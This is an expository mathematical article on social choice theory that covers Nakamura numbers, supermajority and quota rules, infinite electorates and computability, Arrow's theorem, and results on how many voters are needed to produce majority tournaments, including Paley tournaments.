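The proof, which Kumabe and Mihara give in a more general setting, starts with two different minimal winning coalitions. There must be at least two, since the members of a single one would all have vetoes. The overlap of the two is smaller than either, so it loses because both are minimal. Since the rule is strong, the coalition of everyone outside the overlap wins. These three coalitions have no common member, so the Nakamura number is at most three. It cannot be two, because a monotonic rule with two winning coalitions that share no member is improper. In the five-member committee, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} overlap in member 3, so the third coalition is {1, 2, 4, 5}.

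If a strong rule has a veto player, that player is a dictator. Any coalition without the veto player loses, so its complement wins because the rule is strong, even when the complement is the veto player alone. A rule that settles every comparison between two alternatives therefore cannot guarantee an undominated alternative among three unless it has a dictator.

To have a Nakamura number above three without a veto player, a rule must let some pairs of complementary coalitions both lose. When the voters divide that way, the comparison stays undecided. Allowing undecided splits does not guarantee a number above three, however. Majority rule with six voters can produce a three-to-three tie, yet its Nakamura number is still three.

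In an assembly of 100, the range of undecided votes grows with the quota.

| Votes required | Nakamura number | Largest agenda with a guarantee | Votes that decide nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 2 | 50–50 only |
| 67 | 4 | 3 | 34–66 to 66–34 |
| 75 | 4 | 3 | 26–74 to 74–26 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 11–89 to 89–11 |
| 99 | 100 | 99 | 2–98 to 98–2 |
| 100 | infinite | any finite size | 1–99 to 99–1 |

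A quota of 75 guarantees an undominated alternative among three, but it may leave every comparison undecided. The earlier profile with blocks of 34, 33 and 33 members produces a cycle at any quota from 51 to 66. With a quota of 75, no alternative dominates another, so all three are in the core and the assembly has no reason to choose one over another. If members voted by tossing coins, either side would reach 75 votes less than once in a million comparisons. A quota of 67 gives the same guarantee and leaves fewer comparisons undecided.

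The assembly could settle far more comparisons by giving up equal treatment of its members. Suppose that any three of members 1 to 4 can decide a comparison, and the other 96 members have no influence. The Nakamura number is again four, but a comparison is undecided only when these four split two to two, which happens in six of the sixteen ways they can divide.

### Which numbers are possible

Kumabe and Mihara classify rules by whether they are monotonic, proper and strong, and whether they have a veto player. Five of the sixteen combinations are impossible. Four of these have a veto player but are not proper. A rule with a veto player is always proper, because the complement of a winning coalition lacks that player and therefore loses. The fifth is a nonmonotonic strong rule with a veto player, which is impossible because a strong rule with a veto player is a dictatorship, and dictatorships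 are monotonic. The other eleven combinations have the following Nakamura numbers.

| Type of rule | Monotonic | Not monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Has a veto player | infinite | infinite |
| Improper | 2 | 2 |
| Proper and strong, no veto player | 3 | 2 |
| Proper but not strong, no veto player | 3 or more | 2 or more |

Every whole number in the bottom row's ranges is the Nakamura number of some rule. To construct a rule with Nakamura number k, for any k of at least three, Kumabe and Mihara divide the voters into k blocks and let a coalition win if it contains at least k − 1 complete blocks. For example, if a federation needs the unanimous support of at least three of its four regional delegations to act, its rule has a Nakamura number of four, however large the delegations are.

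If a strong rule is not monotonic, some winning coalition loses when certain people join it. Because the rule is strong, the complement of the larger coalition wins. This complement has no member in common with the original coalition, so the number is two.

Kumabe and Mihara derive a nonmonotonic rule from an ordinary vote. Suppose that a proposal passes if at least k − 1 of k members support it, where k is at least three. Call a coalition winning if it can pass the proposal, can defeat it and can also leave the outcome to the others. Any k − 1 members can do all three, but all k members together lose because there are no others to leave the outcome to.

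### Infinite electorates

The table also holds for infinite electorates, provided an algorithm can carry out the rule. An infinite electorate might represent all future generations, or a few people who must decide before they know which of infinitely many circumstances they will face. In the second case, each person in each circumstance counts as a voter.

If no algorithm is required, the limit s + 1 may not help, because there may be no finite winning coalition. Suppose the voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a coalition wins exactly when it leaves out only finitely many of them. No voter has a veto, because the others can win without them. But any finite collection of winning coalitions leaves out only finitely many voters in total, so its coalitions have members in common. The Nakamura number is therefore infinite, and every finite agenda has an undominated alternative. However,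 many comparisons remain undecided. For example, if the even-numbered voters disagree with the odd-numbered ones, neither side wins.

A *nonprincipal ultrafilter* also settles these cases. An ultrafilter is a monotonic list of winning coalitions that includes exactly one of every coalition and its complement, and the overlap of any two coalitions on the list. It is principal if it has a dictator and nonprincipal otherwise. In a finite electorate, the overlap of all the winning coalitions must itself win. If it had two or more members, either one of them would win alone or the rest would win without that person, but no winning coalition can be smaller than the overlap. So the overlap has one member, who is a dictator.

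This argument fails in an infinite electorate, where there may be no minimal winning coalition. Under a nonprincipal ultrafilter, any winning coalition still wins after losing a member. The earlier proof that a proper and strong rule has a Nakamura number of three also starts with minimal winning coalitions, so it fails too.

No algorithm can carry out such a rule. Kumabe and Mihara consider algorithms that receive a program for checking whether any given voter belongs to a coalition, and must work out whether that coalition wins. They prove that if an infinite coalition wins under a rule that such an algorithm can carry out, some finite coalition wins too.

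1. Suppose instead that, for every k, some finite coalition with the same members as S among the first k voters loses.
2. Take any computer program and describe a new coalition that matches S for as long as the program runs. If the program stops after k steps, the coalition continues like a losing one that has matched S so far.
3. The new coalition wins if the program runs forever and loses if it stops. An algorithm for the voting rule would therefore reveal whether any program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve.

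A nonprincipal ultrafilter has no finite winning coalition, because repeated splitting would reduce such a coalition to a single winning voter, who would be a dictator. Any rule that an algorithm can carry out has a finite winning coalition, so no algorithm can carry out a nonprincipal ultrafilter. By the limit s + 1, a rule that an algorithm can carry out also has a finite Nakamura number unless it has a veto player. Kumabe and Mihara also show that such a rule cannot treat all members of an infinite electorate alike, because some finite coalition wins while another of the same size loses.

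### Arrow's theorem

Nakamura's theorem concerns whether a group can always find an undominated alternative, while Arrow's concerns whether it can always rank all the alternatives, possibly with ties. Arrow showed that, with at least three alternatives and finitely many voters, a rule must have a dictator if it produces such a ranking for every profile, satisfies independence and follows unanimous preferences.

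The assembly that requires 75 votes has no dictator and always finds an undominated alternative among three, but it does not always produce a ranking. Suppose half its members rank the alternatives a, c, b and the other half rank them b, a, c. Everyone prefers a to c, but the votes between a and b and between b and c both split 50–50. If these were ties in a ranking, a and c would have to be tied too.

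The same thing can happen whenever a coalition and its complement both lose, so a rule that always produces a ranking must be strong. It must also be proper, since two alternatives cannot each rank above the other. A proper and strong rule without a dictator has a Nakamura number of at most three, so three alternatives are enough for a cycle. This proves Arrow's theorem for simple games. Nakamura's threshold depends on the rule because undecided comparisons can raise it, but Arrow's requirement of a ranking rules them out, so his threshold is always three.

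Relaxing independence alone does not remove the problem. Holliday and Pacuit cite a 1987 theorem by Nick Baigent that replaces independence with a weaker condition, that two profiles with the same preferences between x and y never produce opposite results for them. With at least four alternatives, a rule that meets this condition, follows unanimous preferences and always produces a ranking must still have a veto player.

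Infinite electorates are again an exception. When the winning coalitions form an ultrafilter, the overlap of any two is also a winning coalition. So if one winning coalition prefers a to b and another prefers b to c, the voters in both prefer a to c, and so does the group, which makes its preference transitive. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, recounts that Peter Fishburn used nonprincipal ultrafilters to show that Arrow's conditions are consistent for infinite electorates, a result that Blau apparently knew in 1960 but never published. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann then showed that every rule meeting Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship corresponds to an ultrafilter, which is principal exactly when the rule has a dictator.

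Eastaugh compares the axioms needed to prove Arrow's theorem and Fishburn's theorem. A weak system of arithmetic is enough for Arrow's theorem. Fishburn's theorem, in its general form, requires the axiom of choice, or some weaker substitute, on top of the other usual axioms of set theory. For countable electorates with countably many coalitions and profiles, much weaker axioms are enough, but they still go beyond what algorithms can do. Eastaugh constructs an electorate that a program can describe completely, but for which any non-dictatorial rule that meets Arrow's other conditions could be used to solve the halting problem.

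### A proof from cycles

The short proof above assumes a list of winning coalitions, but Arrow's conditions do not. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) derives the full theorem by constructing cycles, extending a proof by Massimo D'Antoni that did not allow ties.

Livson and Prokopenko consider a rule that meets Arrow's conditions, apart from always producing a ranking, and never produces a cycle through all the alternatives. They first show that it must treat all pairs of alternatives alike and decide every comparison in which no voter is indifferent. They also show that a voter who can prevail against everyone else in one comparison is a dictator. So if a minimal winning coalition has only one member, that person is a dictator. Otherwise, it can be split into two parts, P and Q, with R as the remaining voters. Because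 the coalition is minimal, P and Q each lose alone, so Q and R together win, as do P and R. P and Q together also win. These three winning coalitions have no common member, so they can produce a cycle.

Livson and Prokopenko extend this cycle to any number of alternatives with only three rankings. For five alternatives, they are as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
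| P | a | b | c | d | e |
| Q | e | a | d | c | b |
| R | b | c | d | e | a |

P and Q make *a* beat *b*. P and R make *b* beat *c*, *c* beat *d* and *d* beat *e*, and Q and R make *e* beat *a*. This cycle contains every alternative, which contradicts the assumption, so the rule must have a dictator.

According to Livson and Prokopenko, such a cycle makes it impossible to identify a first-ranked alternative, whereas a cycle of three might leave another alternative that beats all three. That is true if the group must respect every result, but the results are still informative. Here a and b each beat three of the other four alternatives, while e beats only one.

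In their theorem, a cycle can include ties as long as at least one comparison is strict. The assembly with a quota of 75 produces such a cycle when half its members rank the alternatives in the order a, c, b and the other half rank them b, a, c, because a beats c, c ties with b, and b ties with a. But no alternative dominates a or b, so both are in the core.

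## Ties, abstentions and voters with cyclic preferences

When some voters are indifferent, the two kinds of majority that Miller distinguishes can give different results. *Absolute majority* rule requires the support of more than half of all voters, while *relative majority* rule, which he calls simple majority rule, requires only more votes for than against. Duggan (2016), in *Preference exclusions for social rationality*, uses "simple majority" for the absolute rule. The Nakamura numbers given so far for majority rule apply to the absolute rule.

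Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 have Condorcet's rankings (a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b) and voter 4 is indifferent among all three alternatives.

| Comparison | For | Against | Indifferent | Relative majority | Absolute majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 1 | 1 | a wins | undecided |
| b over c | 2 | 1 | 1 | b wins | undecided |
| c over a | 2 | 1 | 1 | c wins | undecided |

The relative rule produces a cycle and an empty core. The absolute rule requires three of the four voters, so no alternative dominates another and all three are in the core. No profile of four voters can produce a cycle of three under the absolute rule, because four voters are the exceptional case in which its Nakamura number is four. The relative rule has no such exception. In an assembly of 100, three members with Condorcet's rankings are enough for a cycle if the other 97 are indifferent.

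There is still a good reason to use the relative rule. Miller presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem about choices between two alternatives, which shows that relative majority is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats the alternatives alike, never lets extra support hurt an alternative, and always lets a single voter break a tie by changing her vote. Absolute majority fails the last condition. If ten members of the assembly prefer x and the rest are indifferent, the comparison is undecided and stays undecided when an eleventh member comes to prefer x.

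### Why a list of winning coalitions is not enough

Relative majority rule is not a simple game. Suppose that voter 1 ranks the alternatives a, b, c, while voter 2 ranks c first and is indifferent between a and b. Then a beats b by one vote to none, but a and c tie at one vote each. In both comparisons, only voter 1 prefers a. In a simple game, {1} would have to be a winning coalition for a to beat b, but then a would also beat c.

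Ferejohn and Fishburn (1977), in *Representations of Binary Decision Rules by Generalized Decisiveness Structures*, allow for indifference by describing a voting rule as a list of pairs of coalitions. The first coalition in a pair contains everyone who prefers x to y, the second contains everyone who prefers y to x, and anyone in neither is indifferent. Relative majority rule consists of all the pairs in which the first coalition is larger than the second. In a simple game the second coalition makes no difference, so a list of first coalitions is enough.

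One of their examples shows that the winning coalitions alone don't determine whether a rule can produce a cycle. Voter 1 decides every comparison in which she has a preference, but when she is indifferent, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The winning coalitions are those that include voter 1, just as in an ordinary dictatorship, so the Nakamura number is infinite. Yet the rule produces a cycle whenever she is indifferent among the three alternatives.

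### Cycles built from pairs

A cycle of m alternatives needs m winning pairs, one for each link. Suppose the rule treats all alternatives alike and voters have rankings, possibly with ties. Ferejohn and Fishburn prove that m winning pairs can form a cycle exactly when every voter who takes a side on any link supports at least one link and opposes at least one.

No ranking lets a voter support at least one link and oppose none, because she would have to place each alternative at least as high as the next all the way around the circle, and at least one of them strictly higher. A voter can, however, support some links and oppose others. Her ranking comes from giving each alternative a height, stepping down at each link she supports, up at each link she opposes, and staying level at the rest. If she supports two links and opposes one, for example, the upward step can be twice as large as each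 downward step, so that she returns to her starting height.

In a simple game, a voter outside a winning coalition can oppose the link that coalition supports. The only obstacle to a cycle is therefore a voter who belongs to all m coalitions, so the condition reduces to Nakamura's.

David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks extended the Nakamura number to all neutral and monotonic rules in their 1999 textbook *Positive Political Theory I*. In terms of pairs, the extended number is the smallest number of winning pairs for which no voter supports some link and opposes none. Ferejohn and Fishburn also require that no voter opposes some link and supports none. That requirement is unnecessary here, because under a monotonic rule such a voter can become indifferent without weakening any link. For relative majority rule, the number is three whenever there are three or more voters.

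Banks's *Acyclic social choice from finite sets* (1995) characterizes the rules that never produce cycles under several combinations of neutrality, monotonicity and other conditions. All these characterizations follow from Ferejohn and Fishburn's result, and Blau and Deb's veto theorem is a corollary.

A supermajority requirement can also be a share of all voters or only of those with a preference. In a cycle of m alternatives, each voter who is not indifferent throughout opposes at least one link and supports at most m − 1. Across the whole cycle, there are therefore at most m − 1 supporting votes for each opposing vote, so at least one link is supported by no more than (m − 1)/m of the votes cast on it. Requiring more than two thirds of the votes cast thus rules out cycles of three in any electorate.

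A threshold of exactly two thirds does not always prevent a cycle of three alternatives. In an assembly of 100, two thirds of all members rounds up to 67 votes, which is enough to prevent one. But if only members with a preference count, one member can be indifferent while the other 99 form three equal groups with Condorcet's rankings. Each alternative in the cycle then beats the next by 66 votes to 33, which meets the threshold.

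### Abstention

Tchantcho and Diffo Lambo (2008), in *A note on the stability of voting games*, study the same problem for votes on whether to replace the status quo with a proposal. In a simple game, abstaining has the same effect as voting against the proposal. They instead use Ariel Rubinstein's 1980 model, in which a voter can vote for, vote against or abstain, and the result depends on who does which. Their necessary and sufficient condition for the core to be nonempty at every profile generalizes Nakamura's theorem. As a corollary, relative majority rule cannot guarantee a nonempty core when there are three or more voters.

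With two voters, relative majority rule never produces a cycle if both have rankings, even with ties. One alternative beats another only if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, so neither voter could oppose any link in a cycle. But a voter with a ranking who supports one link must oppose another. Two voters can produce a cycle if their preferences only have to be acyclic. Suppose voter 1 prefers a to b and b to c but has no preference between a and c, while voter 2 prefers c to a and has no other preferences. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by one vote to none. In Nakamura's theorem, by contrast, the limit is the same for acyclic preferences as for complete rankings.

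Abstention also removes the UN Security Council's protection against cycles, because a permanent member that abstains does not block a decision. Suppose members have rankings and abstain when indifferent. A permanent member that supported any link in a cycle would have to oppose another, and its veto would break the cycle. All five must therefore be indifferent among all the alternatives in the cycle. The nine votes needed for each link must then come from the ten elected members, so at most one of them can fail to support any given link. Since each of the ten must fail to support at least one link, the shortest possible cycle has ten alternatives.

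### Voters with cyclic preferences

Nakamura's theorem assumes that each voter has an acyclic preference. Kumabe and Mihara replace this with the assumption that each voter has a *maximal* alternative on the agenda, meaning that she prefers nothing else on the agenda to it. A diner who likes soup best meets this condition even if she prefers fish to lamb, lamb to pasta and pasta to fish.

The assumption suits a group that learns its agenda before its members report their preferences. Kumabe and Mihara give two reasons to study this case. People may judge the same alternatives differently depending on what else is available, so they may have no single preference over everything that could come up. And, as Arrow pointed out, nobody can observe preferences among alternatives that are not feasible.

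They prove that the core is nonempty at every profile of such preferences if and only if the agenda has fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number. The proof that a small enough agenda guarantees a nonempty core is shorter than the original. Suppose that the core is empty. Then for each alternative x, there is a winning coalition whose members each prefer some alternative to x. A voter in all of these coalitions would have no maximal alternative, because for every alternative there would be another she preferred. The coalitions therefore have no common member. Since there is at most one coalition for each alternative, the agenda has at least as many alternatives as the Nakamura number.

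For the converse, the earlier construction of cyclic profiles gives every voter a ranking with a first choice, so the limit stays the same if voters must have linear orders with a first choice.

Under this weaker assumption, a short agenda still guarantees an undominated alternative, but it no longer rules out cycles. Suppose a committee of five requires four votes, so its Nakamura number is five, and is choosing among four sites.

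| Member | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b, d |
| 2 | b, a, c, d |
| 3 | c, b, a, d |
| 4 and 5 | d first; b over a, c over b, a over c |

Everyone except member 1 prefers b to a, everyone except member 2 prefers c to b, and everyone except member 3 prefers a to c. This produces a cycle of three alternatives, which would be impossible if all five members had acyclic preferences. But only three members prefer anything to d, so d is in the core.

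### Infinite agendas

The theorem also covers infinite agendas. The original proof followed a chain of dominating alternatives until it returned to one already visited, which is certain to happen only on a finite agenda, but the new proof does not use such a chain. The earlier counterexample, in which everyone prefers larger whole numbers to smaller ones, does not meet the new assumption because no voter has a maximal number.

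If a committee's chair has a veto, there is therefore always an undominated way to divide a budget, even among infinitely many possible divisions, as long as each member has a maximal division, because no other division can dominate the chair's maximal one. With finitely many voters and no veto player, the Nakamura number is finite, so an undominated alternative is not guaranteed on any infinite agenda.

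With infinitely many voters, the theorem may have to compare infinite sizes. Under the earlier rule, the voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a coalition wins if it leaves out only finitely many of them. In one example, the agenda is the same whole numbers, and each voter likes her own number best and otherwise prefers larger numbers to smaller ones. Everyone except voter 5 prefers 6 to 5, and the same pattern holds for every other number, so each number loses to the next and the core is empty. The agenda and the smallest collection of winning coalitions with no common member are both countably infinite, so the agenda is not smaller than the Nakamura number.

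In an example from Kumabe and Mihara, the voters are all the real numbers from 0 to 1, and a coalition wins if it leaves out only countably many of them. Countably many winning coalitions together leave out only countably many voters, so some voters belong to all of them. The Nakamura number is therefore uncountable, and if each voter has a maximal alternative in a countable agenda, some alternative in that agenda is undominated.

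### The core without majority dissatisfaction

The proof never uses the fact that the members of a winning coalition prefer the same replacement, so Kumabe and Mihara obtain a stronger result. A voter is dissatisfied with x if she prefers something else on the agenda. The *core without majority dissatisfaction* contains the alternatives with which no winning coalition is entirely dissatisfied. To find it, an organizer could ask voters whether they prefer something else to each alternative, without asking what, and reject the alternative if all members of some winning coalition said yes.

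This stricter core is always part of the ordinary one. It depends only on which alternatives are maximal for each voter, and every alternative in it is maximal for at least one voter. It is nonempty at every profile under exactly the same condition on the number of alternatives.

Under a quota rule, this gives a simple way to find an undominated alternative on a short agenda. If each voter has a single first choice, an alternative is in the stricter core when more than n − q voters rank it first, because fewer than q are then dissatisfied. On the board of nine that requires seven votes, that means at least three voters. With four or fewer alternatives, at least three voters must share a first choice, so the alternative with the most first places is always in the stricter core.

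On longer agendas, the two cores can differ completely. In the earlier example with unranked pairs, three voters decide by majority among four alternatives.

| Voter | Preferences | Maximal alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a over b, b over c, a over d | a |
| 2 | b over c, c over a, b over d | b |
| 3 | c over a, a over b, c over d | c |

The ordinary core is {d}, as before. The stricter core is empty, because all three voters are dissatisfied with d, voters 2 and 3 with a, voters 1 and 3 with b, and voters 1 and 2 with c. This is consistent with the theorem, under which the two cores have the same guarantee over all profiles but need not both be nonempty at each one.

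Kumabe and Mihara concede that rejecting an alternative without agreeing on a replacement may be hard to justify, especially when each alternative describes a complete outcome for society. They suggest that doing so can be useful when the ordinary core is too large, and that it makes more sense in a popularity contest, such as choosing the best economics articles of the year. The objection is strong when a compromise is available, as in Miller's profile where everyone ranks d second. There, d beats every other alternative by majority, but the stricter core is empty because each voter has a different first choice.

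The two guarantees can also differ when the electorate is infinite and an algorithm can list the members of some winning sets but cannot always determine whether a given voter belongs. Kumabe and Mihara illustrate this with a program that helps doctors choose a treatment, where the voters are criteria such as age and blood pressure. The program rejects a treatment if almost every criterion favors some other treatment. With infinitely many treatments, it can keep finding criteria that count against a treatment, but it may never confirm that a particular criterion does not. For such rules, the exact limit for the stricter core is a different number, which they call the kappa number. Any agenda below this limit also guarantees a nonempty ordinary core, but the ordinary core can be nonempty at every profile even when the stricter core is empty at some profiles.

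## Which cyclic patterns can occur, and how many voters they take

Nakamura's theorem concerns whether a rule can produce a cycle at all. In 1953 David McGarvey proved that majority rule, with enough voters, can produce the pairwise results of any tournament, however many cycles it contains, even if every voter must have a linear order. A small committee can produce only some of these patterns.

### McGarvey's construction

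Suppose there are four alternatives and we want a to beat b. Two voters can bring this about without affecting any other comparison.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c | d |
| Voter 2 | d | c | a | b |

Both voters prefer a to b. They disagree about each of the other five pairs, so their votes on those pairs cancel. With more alternatives, the first voter ranks a first, b second and the rest in any order, while the second ranks the rest in the opposite order, followed by a and then b.

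To build a whole tournament, we add two such voters for each result we want. Both of those voters support the result, and every other pair of voters splits one to one on it, so the margin is two votes. A tournament on n alternatives has n(n − 1)/2 results, so n(n − 1) voters are enough. With four alternatives, that makes twelve voters, and every result is seven to five.

For the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the method uses six voters, two for each result. It produces the first result with the rankings a, b, c and c, a, b; the second with b, c, a and a, b, c; and the third with c, a, b and b, c, a. These are the three rankings from Condorcet's paradox, each appearing twice.

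The construction also allows ties, because we can leave out the two voters for any pair that should tie. It uses eight voters to make a beat b, b beat c, c beat d and d beat a while the other two pairs tie. That is more than necessary, since the four voters in the earlier example with a quota of three produce the same pattern.

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan point out that when the number of voters is even and there are no ties, the winner of each comparison leads by at least two votes, so removing any one voter doesn't change any result. The smallest electorate that can produce a given tournament therefore has an odd number of voters. Any larger odd electorate can produce it too, because adding two voters with opposite rankings doesn't change any margin.

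### Why every majority cycle contains a cycle of three

A tournament that contains a cycle always contains one of length three. To prove it, suppose that x₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats x₃ and so on up to xₖ, which beats x₁, and that k is at least four. If x₃ beats x₁, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a cycle of three. Otherwise x₁ beats x₃, and we can skip x₂, which leaves a cycle of k − 1 alternatives. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

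For example, Livson and Prokopenko give the cycle a, b, c, d, e. Since a also beats c, we can skip b. Since a also beats d, we can then skip c, which leaves the cycle a, d, e.

The proof requires a winner between x₁ and x₃. Under a supermajority rule that comparison may be undecided, and then neither step applies. This is why the earlier committee of four could have a cycle of four alternatives with no cycle of three inside it.

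A longer cycle can also survive when some of a tournament's results are set aside to break every cycle of three, because each result set aside leaves a pair undecided. In every tournament on up to ten alternatives, breaking all the cycles requires setting aside no more results than breaking the cycles of three. But Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found a tournament on eleven alternatives, which three voters can produce, where setting aside 16 results can break all 55 cycles of three, while breaking every cycle takes 17.

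### How many voters are enough for every tournament

McGarvey's n(n − 1) voters are far more than necessary. In 1959 Richard Stearns showed that n + 2 are enough, and in 1964 Paul Erdős and Leo Moser reduced the number to a constant multiple of n/log n.

Apart from the constant, no construction can do better. Stearns noticed that simple counting proves this, according to Shelah, in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*. Each pair of alternatives has two possible winners, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) tournaments on n alternatives. Each voter has n! possible rankings, so k voters have (n!)ᵏ profiles, and each profile produces at most one tournament. If k voters can produce every tournament, then

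(n!)ᵏ ≥ 2^(n(n−1)/2), so k ≥ n(n − 1) / (2 log₂ n!).

Since n! is less than nⁿ, it follows that k is greater than (n − 1)/(2 log₂ n). The table compares the constructions with this limit, rounded up to an odd number.

| Alternatives | McGarvey's voters | Stearns's voters | Fewest that counting allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12 | 3 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 102 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,002 | 59 |

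The limit applies to producing every tournament, but some large tournaments need very few voters. If an odd number of alternatives are arranged in a circle and each beats the half of the others that come after it, every alternative is in a cycle, yet three voters are enough for a circle of any size. With five alternatives, the rankings a, b, c, d, e; d, e, a, b, c; and c, e, b, d, a make each alternative beat the next two by two votes to one. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, prove that three voters can produce any *locally transitive* tournament, meaning one where, for each alternative, there are no cycles among those it beats or among those that beat it.

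### What three voters can produce

Many applications have few voters and many alternatives. *It Only Takes a Few* (Brandt, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a program that combines the rankings of several search engines, with the engines as voters and the web pages as alternatives.

Among three voters, any two settle the pairs they agree on, and the third decides the rest. Three voters can therefore produce a tournament exactly when its results can be divided into a set that two voters could agree on while disagreeing about every other pair, and a set without cycles. The first set must be transitive because both voters' rankings are.

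Three voters can produce every tournament on seven alternatives but not every tournament on eight. In 2009, Shepardson and Tovey found one on eight that three voters cannot produce, and in 2013 Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger checked by computer that there is none on seven. There are exactly 96 such tournaments on eight alternatives, counting two as the same if renaming the alternatives turns one into the other.

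Three voters cannot produce any of the 96 tournaments, for the same reason in each case. Each tournament has 28 results, one for every pair of its eight alternatives. Among these is a set of 20 results for which no ranking agrees with more than 13. Three voters can therefore give those 20 results at most 39 votes, but a majority for each result requires two votes, or 40 in all.

As the number of alternatives grows, tournaments that three voters cannot produce soon become common. There are 903,753,248 tournaments on eleven alternatives, again ignoring the alternatives' names, and Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan find that three voters can produce 382,625,248 of them, or about 42%.

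### Predictability

The counting argument for eight alternatives suggests a general test. Shepardson and Tovey defined the *predictability* of a tournament as the largest share such that some electorate, of any size, gives every result in the tournament at least that share of the votes. Predictability is also the value of a guessing game in which one player picks a pair of alternatives and the other, without knowing the pair, picks a ranking of all the alternatives. The second player wins if the ranking orders the pair as the tournament does. The value of the game is the best chance of winning that the second player can guarantee by picking a ranking at random with suitable probabilities. The two definitions agree because the second player can pick a random voter from an electorate and use that voter's ranking.

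A tournament without cycles has a predictability of 1, since all voters can have the same ranking. Any other tournament contains a cycle of three, and no ranking agrees with more than two of the three results in it, so its predictability is at most 2/3. For the 96 tournaments that three voters cannot produce, it is 13/20, because the first player can choose at random among the 20 results that make three voters insufficient, and no ranking agrees with more than 13 of them.

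For most tournaments on a long agenda, no electorate can back every result with much more than half of the votes. Alon proves in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* that for every tournament on n alternatives, some electorate gives each result a lead of at least 1/(16√n) of the votes. With 100 alternatives that is one vote in 160, compared with two in 9,900 under McGarvey's construction. For almost all tournaments, no electorate can improve on Alon's bound by more than a constant factor, because even the best ranking agrees with only slightly more than half of the results in a typical large tournament. The excess is at most a constant multiple of n^(3/2), while the number of results grows like n², so averaging over the voters shows that the smallest lead is at most a constant multiple of 1/√n. A rule that requires a fixed share of the votes above one half, such as 51%, therefore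 cannot produce most of the tournaments on a long enough agenda, however many people vote.

If an odd number k of voters produce a tournament, each pairwise winner gets at least (k + 1)/2 votes, so the predictability must be at least (k + 1)/(2k). This is 2/3 for three voters and 3/5 for five. Shepardson and Tovey asked whether the converse is true, meaning that k voters can produce any tournament that meets this threshold. If it were, we could find how many voters a tournament needs by solving a linear program, which is much easier than searching through profiles.

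Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan show that it is false. For three voters, the smallest counterexamples have ten alternatives, and there are 1,013 of them. A counterexample that is easier to describe has eleven alternatives, numbered from 0 to 10 around a circle, and each beats those 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 places ahead. Six voters can produce this tournament with every result four to two, so its predictability is 2/3, but no three voters can produce it. In calculating predictability, each of the six voters can count as half a voter in a committee of three. The same difference between fractions and whole numbers caused the gap in the earlier packing example with eleven voters.

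Removing any one of the six voters leaves five who still produce the tournament, because each result becomes four to one or three to two.

### Five voters and the Paley tournaments

Nobody knows the smallest number of alternatives for which there is a tournament that five voters cannot produce. Counting profiles had shown that 41 alternatives are enough. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan reduced this to 38 by counting only tournaments in which all alternatives win as nearly as possible the same number of comparisons. Once we fix how many comparisons each alternative wins, four of the voters' rankings leave at most one possible tournament, so there are far fewer cases to count. Counting shows that a tournament five voters cannot produce exists, but it does not identify one. The smallest known example had more than 600 million alternatives.

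To find smaller ones, they turned to *Paley tournaments*, which are very evenly balanced. A Paley tournament has q alternatives, numbered from 0 to q − 1 around a circle, where q is a prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Each alternative beats those whose distance ahead of it is a nonzero remainder left when a square number is divided by q. For q = 7, the squares 1, 4 and 9 leave remainders of 1, 4 and 2, and larger squares leave only these or zero, so each alternative beats those 1, 2 and 4 places ahead. For q = 23, each alternative beats eleven others, and for any two alternatives, exactly five others lose to both.

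The table shows how far counting votes can settle whether five voters can produce these tournaments. Each result needs at least three votes.

| Alternatives | Results | Most that one ranking agrees with | Votes needed | Most that five voters can supply | Possible with five voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55 | 35 | 165 | 175 | yes |
| 19 | 171 | 107 | 513 | 535 | yes |
| 23 | 253 | 161 | 759 | 805 | no |
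| 31 | 465 | 285 | 1,395 | 1,425 | no |
| 43 | 903 | 543 | 2,709 | 2,715 | no |

Five voters could supply enough votes in every row, so predictability does not rule out any of these tournaments. The tournaments with 11 and 23 alternatives have the same predictability, 7/11, but five voters can produce only the one with 11.

With 43 alternatives there are only six votes to spare, and the first proof of impossibility used this. A voter can agree with at most 543 results. If four of the five voters each agreed with 541 or fewer, they would use up at least eight spare votes, so at least two voters must agree with 542 or 543. In any cycle of three, each result can have at most two opponents, which allows six opposing votes. Each of the five voters must oppose at least one of the results, so at most one voter can oppose two. A computer went through the more than 1.6 billion rankings that agree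 with at least 542 results and found that, for any two of them, there is a cycle of three in which both oppose two results. Two such voters therefore cannot belong to the same committee.

With 23 alternatives, the 46 spare votes leave too many rankings for this method. Another group had already spent six weeks on this case using a SAT solver, a general-purpose program for problems with true-or-false variables, without getting an answer.

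### A search that places one alternative at a time

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan settled the case of 23 alternatives with a search designed for the problem.

1. They choose five of the alternatives and list every way in which five voters could rank them and produce the required results. Since it does not matter which voter has which ranking, there are 8,031 such starting points.
2. They use the symmetry of the tournament to discard most of these. Renaming the alternatives can turn any result of a Paley tournament into any other while preserving the whole pattern. So if any profile works, there is one in which some voter's first and second choices are one of just two chosen pairs. This leaves 2,591 starting points.
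3. For each alternative not yet placed, they list all the combinations of positions it could take in the five rankings without spoiling its results against those already there. They insert the alternative with the fewest possibilities and shorten the other lists accordingly. When some alternative has no possibilities left, they go back and try a different position for an earlier one.
4. If every starting point fails, no five voters can produce the tournament.

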